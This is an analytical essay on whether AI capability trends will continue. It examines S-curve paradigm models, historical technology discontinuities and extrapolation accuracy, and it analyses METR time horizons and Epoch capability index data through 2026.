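But look at where the early growth comes from. A sigmoid is never zero, and far to the left of its inflection point it grows at its full exponential rate. In the theorem, a technology whose heyday lies twenty years off therefore adds as much to growth today as one that is about to take over. It is as if transistors had been speeding up the calculators of 1890. The number of technologies is also fixed in advance, so the growth rate can only fall. The theorem is sound mathematics, but it cannot tell us what happens when new technologies join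 along the way. (The version that Ge and colleagues fit to AI data avoids part of the problem, because it gives a model credit for reasoning only if its makers trained it to reason.)

A small change fixes this. Let each paradigm do nothing before it arrives, and then multiply capability by ten as it matures. One way to write it is

capability = 10^σ((t − t₁)/s) · 10^σ((t − t₂)/s) · …

where t₁, t₂ and so on are the midpoints of the successive paradigms and s sets how quickly each one matures. Every factor starts at 1 and ends at 10. If a paradigm comes along every two years, capability grows tenfold every two years, and the average doubling time is 24 × log₁₀2, or 7.2 months. If paradigms come every four years, it is 14.4 months. The general rule is

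average doubling time = interval between paradigms × ln 2 / ln(multiplier)

| Each paradigm multiplies capability by | One every 2 years | One every 4 years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 15.1 months | 30.3 months |
| 10 | 7.2 months | 14.4 months |
| 100 | 3.6 months | 7.2 months |

(The resemblance to METR's seven months is deliberate and proves nothing.)

The resulting trend can look smooth. If s is half a year, a paradigm takes about 2.2 years to go from 10% to 90% of its gain on a logarithmic scale. With one paradigm every two years, the doubling time varies between 6.3 and 8.4 months. On a chart, ordinary measurement error would hide the transitions between paradigms. Kurzweil is therefore right that a straight line can contain many paradigm shifts, and that a forecaster can learn something from such a line about how much progress shifts have delivered per year.

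But a forecaster also needs to know how large and frequent the shifts are and whether another is coming, and the slope alone does not show this. A tenfold gain every two years and a hundredfold gain every four produce the same average. Suppose that neither the paradigm due in year ten of the example nor any other arrives. By year ten the doubling time has lengthened from about 7 months to more than eight years, after a decade in which the trend appeared to be holding.

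The example also assumes that machine intelligence needs a shift of the usual size. If it needs a far bigger shift than any that built the trend, the average rate of ordinary shifts is not much of a guide. Ge and colleagues say their multiplying assumption is plausible but still needs validation. They leave it to people who know the field to judge whether to expect another breakthrough as big as reasoning.

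### Picking up where the old paradigm stalled

Kurzweil expected some other technology to take over from Moore's Law "without missing a beat", as quoted in The New York Review of Books. Scott Alexander made a similar claim about AI in his May 2026 Astral Codex Ten essay on new paradigms. He wrote that a new paradigm is most likely to start wherever large language models stop working, and that it will be "going at the same rate".

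Alexander argues that AI companies won't risk an untried design while scaling the current one still brings gains. If the gains stop, they will spend a few confused months trying the proposals they already have until something works. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, but most of that time went on scaling up, and the data centres will already be built for the next design. Alexander accepts that later ideas may be harder to find. He thinks growth in the number of researchers usually cancels this out and keeps the time between advances roughly constant.

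The claim about speed fits the historical cases poorly. Kurzweil's doubling times fell from three years to two and then to one, and airspeed records rose eight times as fast after 1956 as before it. In both cases, a forecaster who assumed "the same rate" would have predicted too little progress, so neither case supports the hope that a new paradigm means delay.

It is harder to say whether there will be a pause. Modis thinks that S-curves are typically separated by lulls about as long as the bursts of growth. For example, the stable chemical elements were discovered in four phases over three centuries, and Italian railways spread in three waves. On that pattern, a decade of rapid progress would lead to a decade of slow progress, not a few months of confusion. His failed internet forecast is a reason not to rely too heavily on his rules. He also thinks that a chain of S-curves follows a larger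 S-curve, so the succession eventually ends.

Kurzweil takes ever shorter gaps between paradigms as evidence of acceleration, whereas Modis thinks a technology is nearing its limit once its product lifetimes have peaked and begun to shrink. By his figures, if computer models were replaced three times as often as they used to be, the technology would be about 87 per cent exhausted. The two cases differ in the size of the steps, which in Modis's scheme shrink along with the lifetimes.

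Transport shows that the next paradigm may not come. Kurzweil concedes that transport has levelled off at the top of an S-curve, and he explains that communication technology now meets many of the needs that travel used to meet, leaving little pressure to find something new. This is reasonable, but it makes his law conditional: a new paradigm takes over if enough people still want more of the same thing and are willing to pay for it. AI meets that condition at the moment, but demand doesn't guarantee a discovery. Collections of long trends make such discoveries look more reliable than they are, because they leave out fields where progress stopped when no successor was found.

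Two parts of Alexander's argument are also in some tension. A new S-curve begins slowly, so the overall line stays straight only if the successor is already growing before the old paradigm stalls. Yet he says the leading companies won't risk pursuing a successor until the old paradigm stalls, so his argument needs someone else to have done the early work. That may well happen, since LeCun and others are working on alternatives, but "at the same rate" seems to me optimistic rather than the most likely outcome.

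### Bends called too early

Forecasters who expect a trend to flatten have often been wrong. Scott Alexander's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, on Astral Codex Ten, collects examples. In countries with falling birth rates, he says, United Nations demographers repeatedly projected that the decline was about to slow, but it continued at the same pace. He allows that South Korea's birth rate may have levelled out last year, while Colombia's and Chile's are still falling.

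Alexander's other case is solar power. Successive editions of the *World Energy Outlook* showed new installations levelling off, but they kept growing each year. (Alexander expands WEO as "World Energy Organization", but the *Outlook* is the International Energy Agency's annual report.) This criticism is somewhat too strong, because the *Outlook* presents scenarios that depend on assumed government policies, not plain forecasts. Still, scenarios that underestimate growth every year are of little use for planning a power grid.

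Kurzweil tells a similar story about the human genome. In 1985, he says, biochemists had just spent a year transcribing one ten-thousandth of it, and they scoffed at a plan to finish in fifteen years. The job would have taken 10,000 years at a constant pace, but only a little over thirteen if the pace doubled every year.

Alexander's and Kurzweil's examples show that knowing "every exponential ends" doesn't help predict when a particular one will end. They don't establish how often people predict a slowdown too early, because Alexander picked his for a mock hall of fame and Kurzweil picked his to win an argument. Alexander's counterexample is the airspeed record, which did stop rising. By his account, each generation of engines improved until it reached its limits and a better one replaced it, up to the ramjet at about 3,500 kilometres an hour. After that, nobody had enough reason to pay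 for a successor.

He thinks a good engineer could have worked out that speed limit in advance, and a good economist could have seen that no country would fund the next step. When nobody understands a trend that well, he uses Lindy's law, the rule that we should expect something of unknown lifespan to last about as long again as it already has. He places AI between these cases because forecasters know what data centres cost, but not why scaling laws work or whether they might stop.

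## How often technologies have jumped off their trends

To estimate how often trends break, a forecaster needs a large collection of trends and a count of the breaks. Individual examples, such as birth rates and solar panels, can't provide that estimate because people choose them to make a point. AI Impacts has done something close to this count for sudden jumps, and two researchers at Oxford have tested how well simple extrapolation would have predicted the costs of several dozen technologies.

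### How AI Impacts counted

AI Impacts (2019) started by asking for dramatic examples and collected around ninety changes that might have been discontinuous, many of them suggested in reply to questions on Facebook and Quora. For promising suggestions, they then looked for a measure with enough historical data. For example, they tested Eli Whitney's cotton gin by the pounds of cotton one person could gin in a day. They ended up with 38 trends in about 21 areas, including the height of buildings, the span of bridges and deaths from syphilis.

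To express a jump in years of earlier progress, AI Impacts had to choose a shape for the earlier trend, usually a straight line or an exponential. The choice can change the answer greatly. The SS Great Eastern, a nineteenth-century steamship, seems to have weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. Measured against exponential growth in the size of Royal Navy warships (the best long record available), it was about 400 years early. But the warships had been growing along something closer to a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity at a fixed date, in this case the late 1860s. Measured against that curve, the Great Eastern was only 11 or 13 years early. Ships did not keep growing along the curve, and on many measures it took about forty years for anyone to build one larger than the Great Eastern.

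AI Impacts calls a discontinuity "robust" if the earlier trend was clear enough that the new point falls outside any plausible continuation of it. This is a subjective judgement. AI Impacts calculated that Egypt's Meidum Pyramid was more than a thousand years ahead of the earlier trend, but did not count it as robust because the trend was unclear by then. The Pyramid of Djoser, built not long before, had itself been a huge jump.

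These are the totals:

| | Ten years or more | A century or more |
|---|---|---|
| Trends with at least one discontinuity | 20 of 38 | 15 of 38 |
| Discontinuities found | 88 | 39 |
| Robust discontinuities | 20 | 14 |
| Events behind all of them | 63 | 29 |
| Events behind the robust ones | 15 | 10 |

There are fewer events than discontinuities because one event can cause a jump in several trends. Katja Grace's *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020), a blog post by one of the investigators, gives the number of trends as 37 at the start and 38 in its summary, without explaining the difference. Her percentages fit 38, since 20 out of 38 is 53 per cent and 20 out of 37 would be 54.

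### Three jumps and a famous invention without one

Explosives are rated by how much TNT would do the same job as a given weight of them. Over about a thousand years, this figure rose from around 0.5 to 2. In 1945, nuclear weapons raised it to about 4,500. AI Impacts puts the discontinuity at roughly 7,000 years. A quick calculation shows where a number of that size comes from. Going from 0.5 to 2 takes two doublings, so the old pace was one doubling every 500 years. Going from 2 to 4,500 takes about eleven more, or some 5,600 years. (On a straight line, the same jump would be worth three million years.)

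The result also depends on what the forecaster measures. Grace reports that nuclear weapons were not clearly cheaper than conventional explosives for the same destructive power, although the cost estimates are very uncertain. A forecaster tracking cost might have seen no jump in 1945.

The first intercontinental ballistic missile, which the Soviet Union tested in August 1957, increased the speed of carrying a weapon across the Atlantic by as much as about 500 years of progress at the earlier rate. The missile flew at about 10,000 knots, while the previous record in the data was 288 knots, set by an aircraft in 1945. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, so it has to be going extremely fast to cross an ocean. By Grace's simplified calculation, the shortest Atlantic crossing needs about 7,000 knots, so any ballistic missile that could make the crossing would have far exceeded the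 previous record.

Grace points out that someone watching the right trends could have predicted this jump. Rocket speeds were rising faster than aircraft speeds, and physics gave the speed at which a rocket would reach another continent. The first non-stop transatlantic flight, in 1919, followed a similar pattern. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for years, but they didn't count toward the record until one could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. By then they were around four times as fast as the best passenger liners. These cases count against the claim that past data carry no information about a coming shift, since the trend in the new technology carried a good deal even though the old record carried almost none.

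Superconductors are materials that conduct electricity without resistance when cold enough. Until 1986, the highest temperature at which any known material superconducted rose by about 0.41 kelvin a year. Physicists understood the accepted theory, published in 1957, to rule out superconduction above about 30 kelvin. In 1986, researchers found a ceramic that superconducted at around 30 kelvin, and the following year another ceramic passed 90. AI Impacts counts the second discovery as a jump equal to 140 years of progress at the earlier rate. The record then rose by 5.7 kelvin a year. The trend and the theory had both suggested slow progress, and both were wrong. A theoretical argument that current AI methods have a hard limit could also be wrong, because it may depend on assumptions that nobody has thought to question.

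Penicillin produced no measurable jump in progress against syphilis, one of its main early uses. The investigators found no discontinuity of even ten years in American syphilis deaths between 1916 and 2015. Deaths did fall steeply around the time penicillin was introduced, but the fastest drop came slightly before doctors could have been using it widely. A tentative reading of the medical literature suggests that penicillin was not much more effective than the drug before it, provided that patients took the drug. It was far less unpleasant, which made people more likely to accept treatment. Treatments had already been improving so quickly that even a great drug could fail to stand out from the trend. Penicillin's predecessor was nicknamed the "magic bullet", and shortly before that doctors had been treating syphilis with mercury and deliberate infection with malaria.

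### Why the totals are not a base rate

About 40 per cent of the technologies in the table experienced a century-sized jump, but the investigators went looking for jumps, so the sample contains far more of them than a random collection of trends would. AI Impacts therefore treats its figures as a loose upper bound on how common discontinuities are in similar trends. The true rate could still exceed this bound, because the investigators examined some trends over short periods and may have missed jumps outside them.

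Grace found that large robust discontinuities occurred at an average rate of about 0.1 per cent per trend per year, but accounted for about 14 per cent of all the progress in an average trend. So although a jump in any given trend next year is unlikely, the chance that progress will cross a particular threshold in a jump is too large to ignore. The yearly rate is low partly because some trends include centuries in which little happened, whereas most of the jumps came after 1800.

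A bigger difficulty for AI is that on a fast trend, only an enormous jump equals ten years of progress. Suppose METR's time horizon doubles every seven months. Ten years of progress is then about 17 doublings, or a factor of roughly 145,000. If a new system went straight from tasks that take a person an hour to tasks that take a working year of 2,000 hours, it would be about 6.4 years ahead of the trend. Most people would find that shocking, but it would fall short of the ten years needed for the AI Impacts list. A finding that ten-year jumps are uncommon therefore gives little reassurance to someone forecasting a trend this steep.

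Grace writes that discontinuities are more common than she had thought, "though still not that common". She also noticed that 15 of the 38 trends had a fairly sharp change in their rate of progress, and that in 14 of those 15 at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. She describes this as a quick observation that needs checking, but if the pattern is real, a forecaster who sees a jump should expect faster progress afterwards. The pattern fits the superconductors, and it is a reason to be careful with AI Impacts' working rule of keeping the old rate after a single jump.

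The number of discontinuities also varied with the type of measure. Sixteen of the trends tracked what the investigators call product features, which are desirable qualities, such as a ship's size, that aren't the product's main purpose. These trends produced 73 of the 88 discontinuities. The six trends that tracked how well a product did its main job produced two, neither as large as a century of progress at the earlier rate. Six is a small sample, but the difference makes sense, because a rich enthusiast can choose to build an extremely large ship, while it is hard to leap ahead on something that many competitors are already trying to improve.

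### How well plain extrapolation does

In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) collected cost records for 66 technologies, chosen mainly because data existed, and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. Most are industrial chemicals, but the collection also includes transistors, solar panels, DNA sequencing and Japanese beer. For each technology, they used a method called hindcasting, in which they pretended to be at some date in the past, forecast later costs from the data available by then, and compared the forecasts with what happened.

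Their model is a random walk with drift. If y is the logarithm of a technology's cost, then

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ

where μ is the average yearly change (the drift) and nₜ is that year's random shock. On this model, a bad year moves the starting point for every later year, whereas a forecaster who fits a fixed line expects costs to return to it. The forecast is simply the latest value plus the estimated drift for each year ahead.

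The model also gives the size of the error to expect. Suppose the forecaster estimates the drift from the last m yearly changes and looks τ years ahead. With errors measured in units of K, the estimated size of a typical yearly shock, the average squared error is

(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

The τ inside the brackets comes from shocks that have yet to happen, and no amount of past data removes it. The τ²/m comes from getting the drift slightly wrong, a mistake that grows with every year of the forecast but shrinks as the record gets longer. The fraction at the front allows for having to estimate K as well. Taking square roots gives these typical errors, in units of K:

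| Yearly changes in the record | 1 year ahead | 10 years ahead | 20 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.5 | 7.7 | 14.1 |
| 16 | 1.1 | 4.3 | 7.2 |
| 33 | 1.0 | 3.7 | 5.9 |

To predict a date from a rate of change, it helps to convert these errors into years. Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improve faster also fluctuate more, with K roughly equal to 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of improvement. For a technology whose cost falls by about 10 per cent a year, K is therefore about one year's progress, so the table gives a rough guide to how many years early or late the forecast will be. A forecast ten years ahead, based on 16 yearly changes, would typically miss by about four years.

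Farmer and Lafond made 6,391 hindcasts of up to 20 years, each using only five yearly changes. Errors grew with the horizon at about the predicted rate, but squared errors were around twice as large as the formula implies. This seems to be because good and bad years tend to come in runs. When they added a term for this, the model matched the errors well, although they had chosen the strength of the term to produce that match. With the correction, the typical miss would be nearly six years instead of four.

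Longer records gave better forecasts, up to the 16 yearly changes tested in most detail. This matters because old data would be misleading if technologies' underlying rates of progress kept changing. Forecasts up to 11 years ahead showed no clear bias. Beyond that, progress tended to be slightly slower than predicted, but fewer technologies had records long enough to test.

The data behind these results include several clear breaks in trend, which Farmer and Lafond left in. They conclude that such breaks are not large or common enough to make forecasting useless. For solar panels, they gave a range of outcomes, including about a 5 per cent chance that the 2030 price would be at or above the 2013 price. A range is much more useful to a planner than a single date, because it shows how wrong the trend might be.

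Farmer and Lafond's test may make extrapolation look more reliable than it is, because they dropped 13 technologies that showed no clear improvement over their whole record, including nuclear electricity, whose cost rose. A forecaster working halfway through that record could not have known which technologies to drop. Their data are also about costs, and the cost of a solar panel has no threshold at which something entirely new happens.

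Farmer and Lafond's success with extrapolation is compatible with AI Impacts' list of jumps. The records of the 53 technologies add up to about 1,000 years. At Grace's rate of 0.1 per cent a year, we would expect that much data to contain about one large robust discontinuity. Extrapolation could therefore do well in thousands of hindcasts even if century-sized jumps were as common as AI Impacts' upper bound allows.

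### Would AI be an exception?

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2018 that a slightly worse version will come before any powerful AI system. A machine that can do most of a scientist's work would be very valuable, even if less so than one that can do all of it, and many companies will be trying to build one. Someone should therefore build and sell the weaker machine first, and people should be able to anticipate the powerful one.

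I find this convincing as a default, but it relies on the worse version being nearly as useful. An aeroplane that can fly nine-tenths of the way across the Atlantic is only slightly worse than one that can fly all the way, but it is useless for the crossing. Slightly worse aeroplanes did exist before 1919, as Christiano's argument would predict, yet the transatlantic record still jumped. The argument also doesn't establish how long the gap between the two versions will be, so the warning could be three weeks or three years.

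Grace lists features of nuclear weapons that might explain their jump, and it is reasonable to check whether AI shares them. Nuclear weapons used a new physical phenomenon that releases far more energy than any chemical reaction, and AI has no obvious equivalent. The Manhattan Project cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, presumably a sharp increase on earlier spending on explosives research. AI also attracts huge sums, but spending that builds up over years is less likely to produce a sudden jump. By the time people understood that nuclear weapons were possible, it was already worth developing them on a huge scale, whereas researchers have been trying to build intelligent machines for decades. Finally, a nuclear chain reaction needs a critical mass of material, but it is much harder to say whether intelligence has a similar threshold.

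Grace has also reviewed the wider case for expecting a jump in AI. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), reports that she found the arguments that AI differs fundamentally from other technologies uncompelling, though not decisively so. The two AI trends in the AI Impacts collection are mildly reassuring. The ratings of the best chess programs had no ten-year jump between 1984 and 2018. Image recognition also had none when the neural network AlexNet won a major competition in 2012, although that trend had only two earlier years of data.

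Shah and colleagues make the most detailed recent case for continuity, because their safety approach depends on it. They assume that general AI capabilities will improve fairly smoothly as developers add computing power, data and research effort. They can tolerate some jumps if they are not too large, frequent or general. A model that suddenly becomes good at one task may still be too weak at others to carry out a complex plan.

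Shah and colleagues argue from history that large jumps are rare in fields where many people are working hard on the same goal. Progress in such fields depends on many smaller problems. If all of them must be solved, a breakthrough on one leaves the others as bottlenecks, and if solving any of them is enough, the gains tend to average out. They cite the AI Impacts investigation as a search through measures that people were trying to improve. That description is too generous, since most of the trends tracked secondary features, and Grace lists the effect of optimisation as an open question. The scarcity of jumps in the six performance trends supports their argument, but only weakly, because the sample is so small.

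The evidence from AI itself is better. One study predicted a model's average error across 17 tasks to within one percentage point, using a twentieth of that model's computing power. Another found that broad benchmark scores could be predicted to within about 20 percentage points when computing power grew tenfold. That margin is wide, but it would rule out a jump from very poor scores to excellent ones.

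Individual tasks are less predictable. Shah and colleagues searched for cases in which a model went from guessing to above 90 per cent accuracy in one step, and found only a few. They describe two: GPT-3 on a set of mathematical word problems, and GPT-4 on a test designed to trip up language models. In both cases, the newer model used around ten times the computing power of the older one or more, so models between them in computing power might have shown gradual improvement.

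Some apparent jumps also come from how answers are scored. Suppose an answer is ten words long and counts as correct only if every word is right. A model that gets each word right 80 per cent of the time will get the whole answer right about 11 per cent of the time. At 95 per cent accuracy per word, that rises to 60 per cent, and at 99 per cent it rises to 90 per cent. A modest improvement in accuracy per word therefore looks like a sudden new ability. Shah and colleagues admit that this doesn't fully defend their assumption, because users often care about the whole answer, and forecasters may think of the smoother measure only after the jump has happened.

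They find threshold effects the most compelling reason to expect a jump. A certain level of coherence in reasoning, for instance, might unlock many new capabilities "all at once". They mention that asking a model to reason step by step starts to help only once the model is large enough. But they expect such thresholds to have minimal impact, because other fields have thresholds too and jumps there are still rare.

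At least three of the ten events behind AI Impacts' large robust discontinuities involved a threshold: the transatlantic flight, the ballistic missile and the atomic bomb. Most thresholds may well pass unnoticed, but if a forecaster has a specific reason to think AI is approaching an important one, the average rate of discontinuities across all technologies is the wrong guide.

Shah and colleagues also make an important exception. They say that the historical record may not apply to a sufficiently large paradigm shift, which could create new problems to work on and a different rate of progress. In that case, they would have to reconsider their whole approach. Their case for continuity describes what to expect if the present paradigm lasts, so it doesn't answer researchers like Steven Byrnes, who expects a new paradigm to bring powerful AI abruptly.

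Even then, continuity doesn't guarantee a predictable date. Shah and colleagues assume that progress is smooth relative to inputs, but explicitly make no such assumption about calendar time. If AI systems begin to do much of the research, effort could grow extremely fast. If machine intelligence is ten doublings of research effort away and each doubling has been taking two years, a forecaster would expect it in twenty years. If each doubling began to take two months instead, machine intelligence would arrive in twenty months, and a graph of capability against effort would show no jump.

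## What AI trends since 2019 show

Shah and colleagues made an exception for large paradigm shifts, and AI may recently have gone through a small one. Until 2024, developers improved language models mainly by scaling up pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text. On 12 September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, its first model trained to reason at length before answering. If a change of method makes old trends useless, forecasts based on earlier models should have failed badly after this release.

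The shift to reasoning models is a mild test, because developers still start with a pre-trained model and then train it to reason. Dosi might well have called that normal progress. But there are good measurements from before and after the shift, and the best known are METR's time horizons.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, March 2025). People and AI systems attempt the same tasks, most of them in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a program can score the answers.

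METR publishes its measurements on a page titled *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which describes the human testers as professionals with about five years' experience on average. METR defines the length of a task as the geometric mean of the times taken by the testers who succeeded. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, report that METR had no usable human times for 29 per cent of its current 228 tasks and used an expert's estimate instead.

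Each AI system gets six attempts at every task. METR then fits a curve relating its chance of success, p, to the human time, t:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

A more capable system has a higher α, and β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. At a 50 per cent chance of success the left-hand side is zero, so

50% horizon = 2^(α/β)

The same curve gives an 80% horizon, which is much shorter. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a reference page that draws on METR's data file, lists about 12 hours at 50% and 70 minutes at 80% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The calculation does not use release dates, so it does not build in the growth in horizons over time.

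An AI system with a two-hour horizon can succeed every time at some two-hour tasks and fail every time at others. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was then about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at roughly a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean that the system works unattended for two hours.

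### The changing doubling time

The first five rows below come from METR's January update, *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). The last two are Metavert's figures from the data file as of October 2026.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32–106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 minutes | 74–201 minutes |
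| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 117–480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 170–729 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours | 5.3–60.6 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | April 2026 | 17.4 hours | 8.5–55.1 hours |

In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, which lowered its estimate of Opus 4.6's time horizon from about 14.5 hours to 12.0.

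How fast the horizon has been doubling depends on where the forecaster starts counting:

| Period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025, as first published | about 7 months | 3.3-fold |
| Since 2019, January 2026 table | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023, January 2026 table | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024, January 2026 table | 89 days | 17-fold |
| Since 2023, after the correction | 129 days | 7.1-fold |

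Dror Poleg, who charts METR's data on his site Old/New, gives 188 days for the whole corrected series.

Some of the measured speed-up comes from a change in the tasks. In January, METR expanded its suite from 170 tasks to 228, and the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although the AI systems had not changed. Estimates for two versions of GPT-4 dropped by 35 and 57 per cent, while GPT-5's rose by 55 per cent, which made the trend line steeper. (METR calls this 20 per cent more rapid progress, but the growth rate rose by about 26 per cent.) Progress also sped up on the old tasks, with doubling times of 196 days since 2019, 165 since 2023 and 109 since 2024. Part of the early growth may also have been easier to achieve than it looks, since Nguyen and Fithian find that two-minute and thirty-minute tasks differ little in difficulty for AI.

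In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, LessWrong user ErnestScribbler (2026) tested how much the results depend on uncertain estimates of how long tasks take people. Doubling times changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis, but counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. This makes sense because multiplying every horizon by the same factor raises the trend line on a log scale without changing its slope.

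An error that grows with task length would change the slope. METR has measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks it estimates take eight hours or more. ErnestScribbler also couldn't test whether METR had given the harder tasks to more skilled people. If it had, long tasks would look shorter than they are, and recent progress would be understated.

### A forecast from February 2025

Imagine a forecaster who has just seen Claude 3.7 Sonnet's result in early 2025 and wants to know the horizon a year later. She uses the long-run rate of about seven months, or 207 days to be definite. Claude Opus 4.6 came out 346 days after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is time for 1.67 doublings:

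60 minutes × 2^1.67 ≈ 191 minutes, or 3.2 hours

METR's figure for Opus 4.6 is 12 hours, nearly four times as long. Her line would not have reached 12 hours until March 2027, so her forecast would have been about thirteen months late.

The 60-minute estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet dates from before METR's March correction and the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 from after it, but this mismatch probably doesn't explain the forecast's miss. The correction lowered the estimates for recent models, so using the uncorrected 14.5 hours for Opus 4.6 would widen the gap. Measurement error is a bigger concern. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet's true horizon was at the top of its interval, the forecast becomes 5.6 hours, which is just inside the interval for Opus 4.6. The size of the miss also depends on which model is compared with the forecast. Opus 4.6 was the strongest performer of its season, while Google's Gemini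 3.1 Pro, released the same month, had a horizon of about 6.4 hours, only twice the original forecast.

A thirteen-month miss sounds terrible for a forecast less than a year ahead, but it is about what Farmer and Lafond's formula would lead us to expect. With six yearly changes in the record, the typical error one year ahead is 1.4K, and for a fast-improving technology K is a little over three-quarters of a year's progress. That comes to roughly thirteen months. (Most of the technologies they studied improved far more slowly, so the comparison is loose.)

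Her forecast was still much better than a straight-line extrapolation. Between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the horizon grew by about 2.4 minutes a month. At that pace, it would have reached only about an hour and a half by February 2026. The old data therefore helped predict what came after the change of method, even though they gave the wrong rate.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, has a broader measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score. Unlike a time horizon, an ECI score has no everyday meaning, but it depends less on any one set of tasks. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* lists the leading scores as 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

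Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score grew about 90 per cent faster after April 2024 than before, at around 15 points a year. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* mentions a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. By that rule, the horizon doubles every four months at 15 points a year, and every seven and a half months at the earlier rate of about eight points a year. Both doubling times are close to METR's figures, but they aren't independent confirmation because the rule comes from models that METR had measured.

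The speed-up appears to begin in April 2024, five months before o1-preview, which doesn't quite fit the idea that reasoning caused it. That date comes from fitting two lines to noisy data, so it could easily be off by a few months, or something else may have started the speed-up.

The fields where the speed-up occurred provide better evidence. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found a speed-up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in those fields, which makes them well suited to reinforcement learning, where developers train models to reason by rewarding correct results. A fourth measure, WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. It tests models without external tools, which has not been a focus of this training. Epoch AI warns that WeirdML V2 has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change of slope would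 be hard to detect.

Progress in Anthropic's models may have sped up again since then. After investigating the company for eleven weeks, METR reported on 5 November 2026 that scores on Anthropic's version of the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause and attributed most of the acceleration by October 2026 to help from AI. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, as Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out.

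It is also hard to tell whether Anthropic's trend jumped or changed slope. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says the public models alone could fit a single jump at Claude Mythos with no change in the rate afterwards, but he thinks the unreleased models rule that out. LessWrong user dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and suspects both a jump and a slope 1.63 times as steep as before.

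Anthropic's acceleration doesn't show that the whole field sped up, and Naam argues that much of it was catching up with rivals. The Russian technology site iXBT, in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), reports that leading models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's internal version of the index. That rate is modestly higher than the 14 points a year that Epoch estimates since late 2024, but far from double.

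### The curve that was supposed to bend

In February 2026, Ge and colleagues published a rival interpretation of METR's data in the same paper as their theorem about multiplied S-curves. They fitted a single sigmoid to the time horizons of 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The curve's inflection point fell on 6 June 2025, which would mean growth was already slowing.

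They also fitted a model with two parts, one for a language model's basic abilities and one for what reasoning adds. In the sigmoid version, basic abilities passed their inflection point on 21 November 2024, soon after o1-preview appeared. Gains from reasoning would pass theirs on 6 June 2026, and progress would then level off.

The paper compares the curves by their mean squared error. Taking the square root turns this into a typical error in minutes:

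| Curve | Mean squared error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Single sigmoid | 27 | 5 minutes |
| Two-part model, sigmoids | 204 | 14 minutes |
| METR's exponential | 340 | 18 minutes |
| Two-part model, flexible curves | 512 | 23 minutes |
| Two-part model, exponentials | 2,875 | 54 minutes |

These figures are weaker support for the sigmoid than they look, because it was the only one of the five curves that Ge and colleagues fitted by minimising this particular error. METR fits its exponential to the logarithms of the horizons, and the two-part models are fitted to success on individual tasks. The errors therefore depend on the method of fitting as well as the shape of the curve, and Ge and colleagues say the comparison isn't fair. They also judge every curve on the same data they used to fit it, so the table can't show how well any of them predicts a new model's performance.

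Measuring errors in raw time gives the newest models the most influence on the fit. Missing GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon of 173 minutes by 10 per cent adds about 300 to the sum of squared errors, while overestimating the original GPT-4's horizon of 5.4 minutes by a factor of two adds only 29. A curve can therefore get years of early growth badly wrong and still score well if it passes close to the last few points, which covered only about a year.

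METR considered a logistic curve but rejected it, because it saw no sign of a slowdown and because early data can't show where such a curve would level off.

The new models soon exceeded the single sigmoid's ceiling. The curve's inflection point was in June 2025, when METR's horizons were about 100 minutes on the task suite that Ge and colleagues used. A sigmoid's ceiling is twice its height at the inflection point, so the implied ceiling was a little over three hours. Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours. METR had already published an estimate of 289 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 in December 2025, before the paper appeared, although the estimate's uncertainty interval included values below the ceiling.

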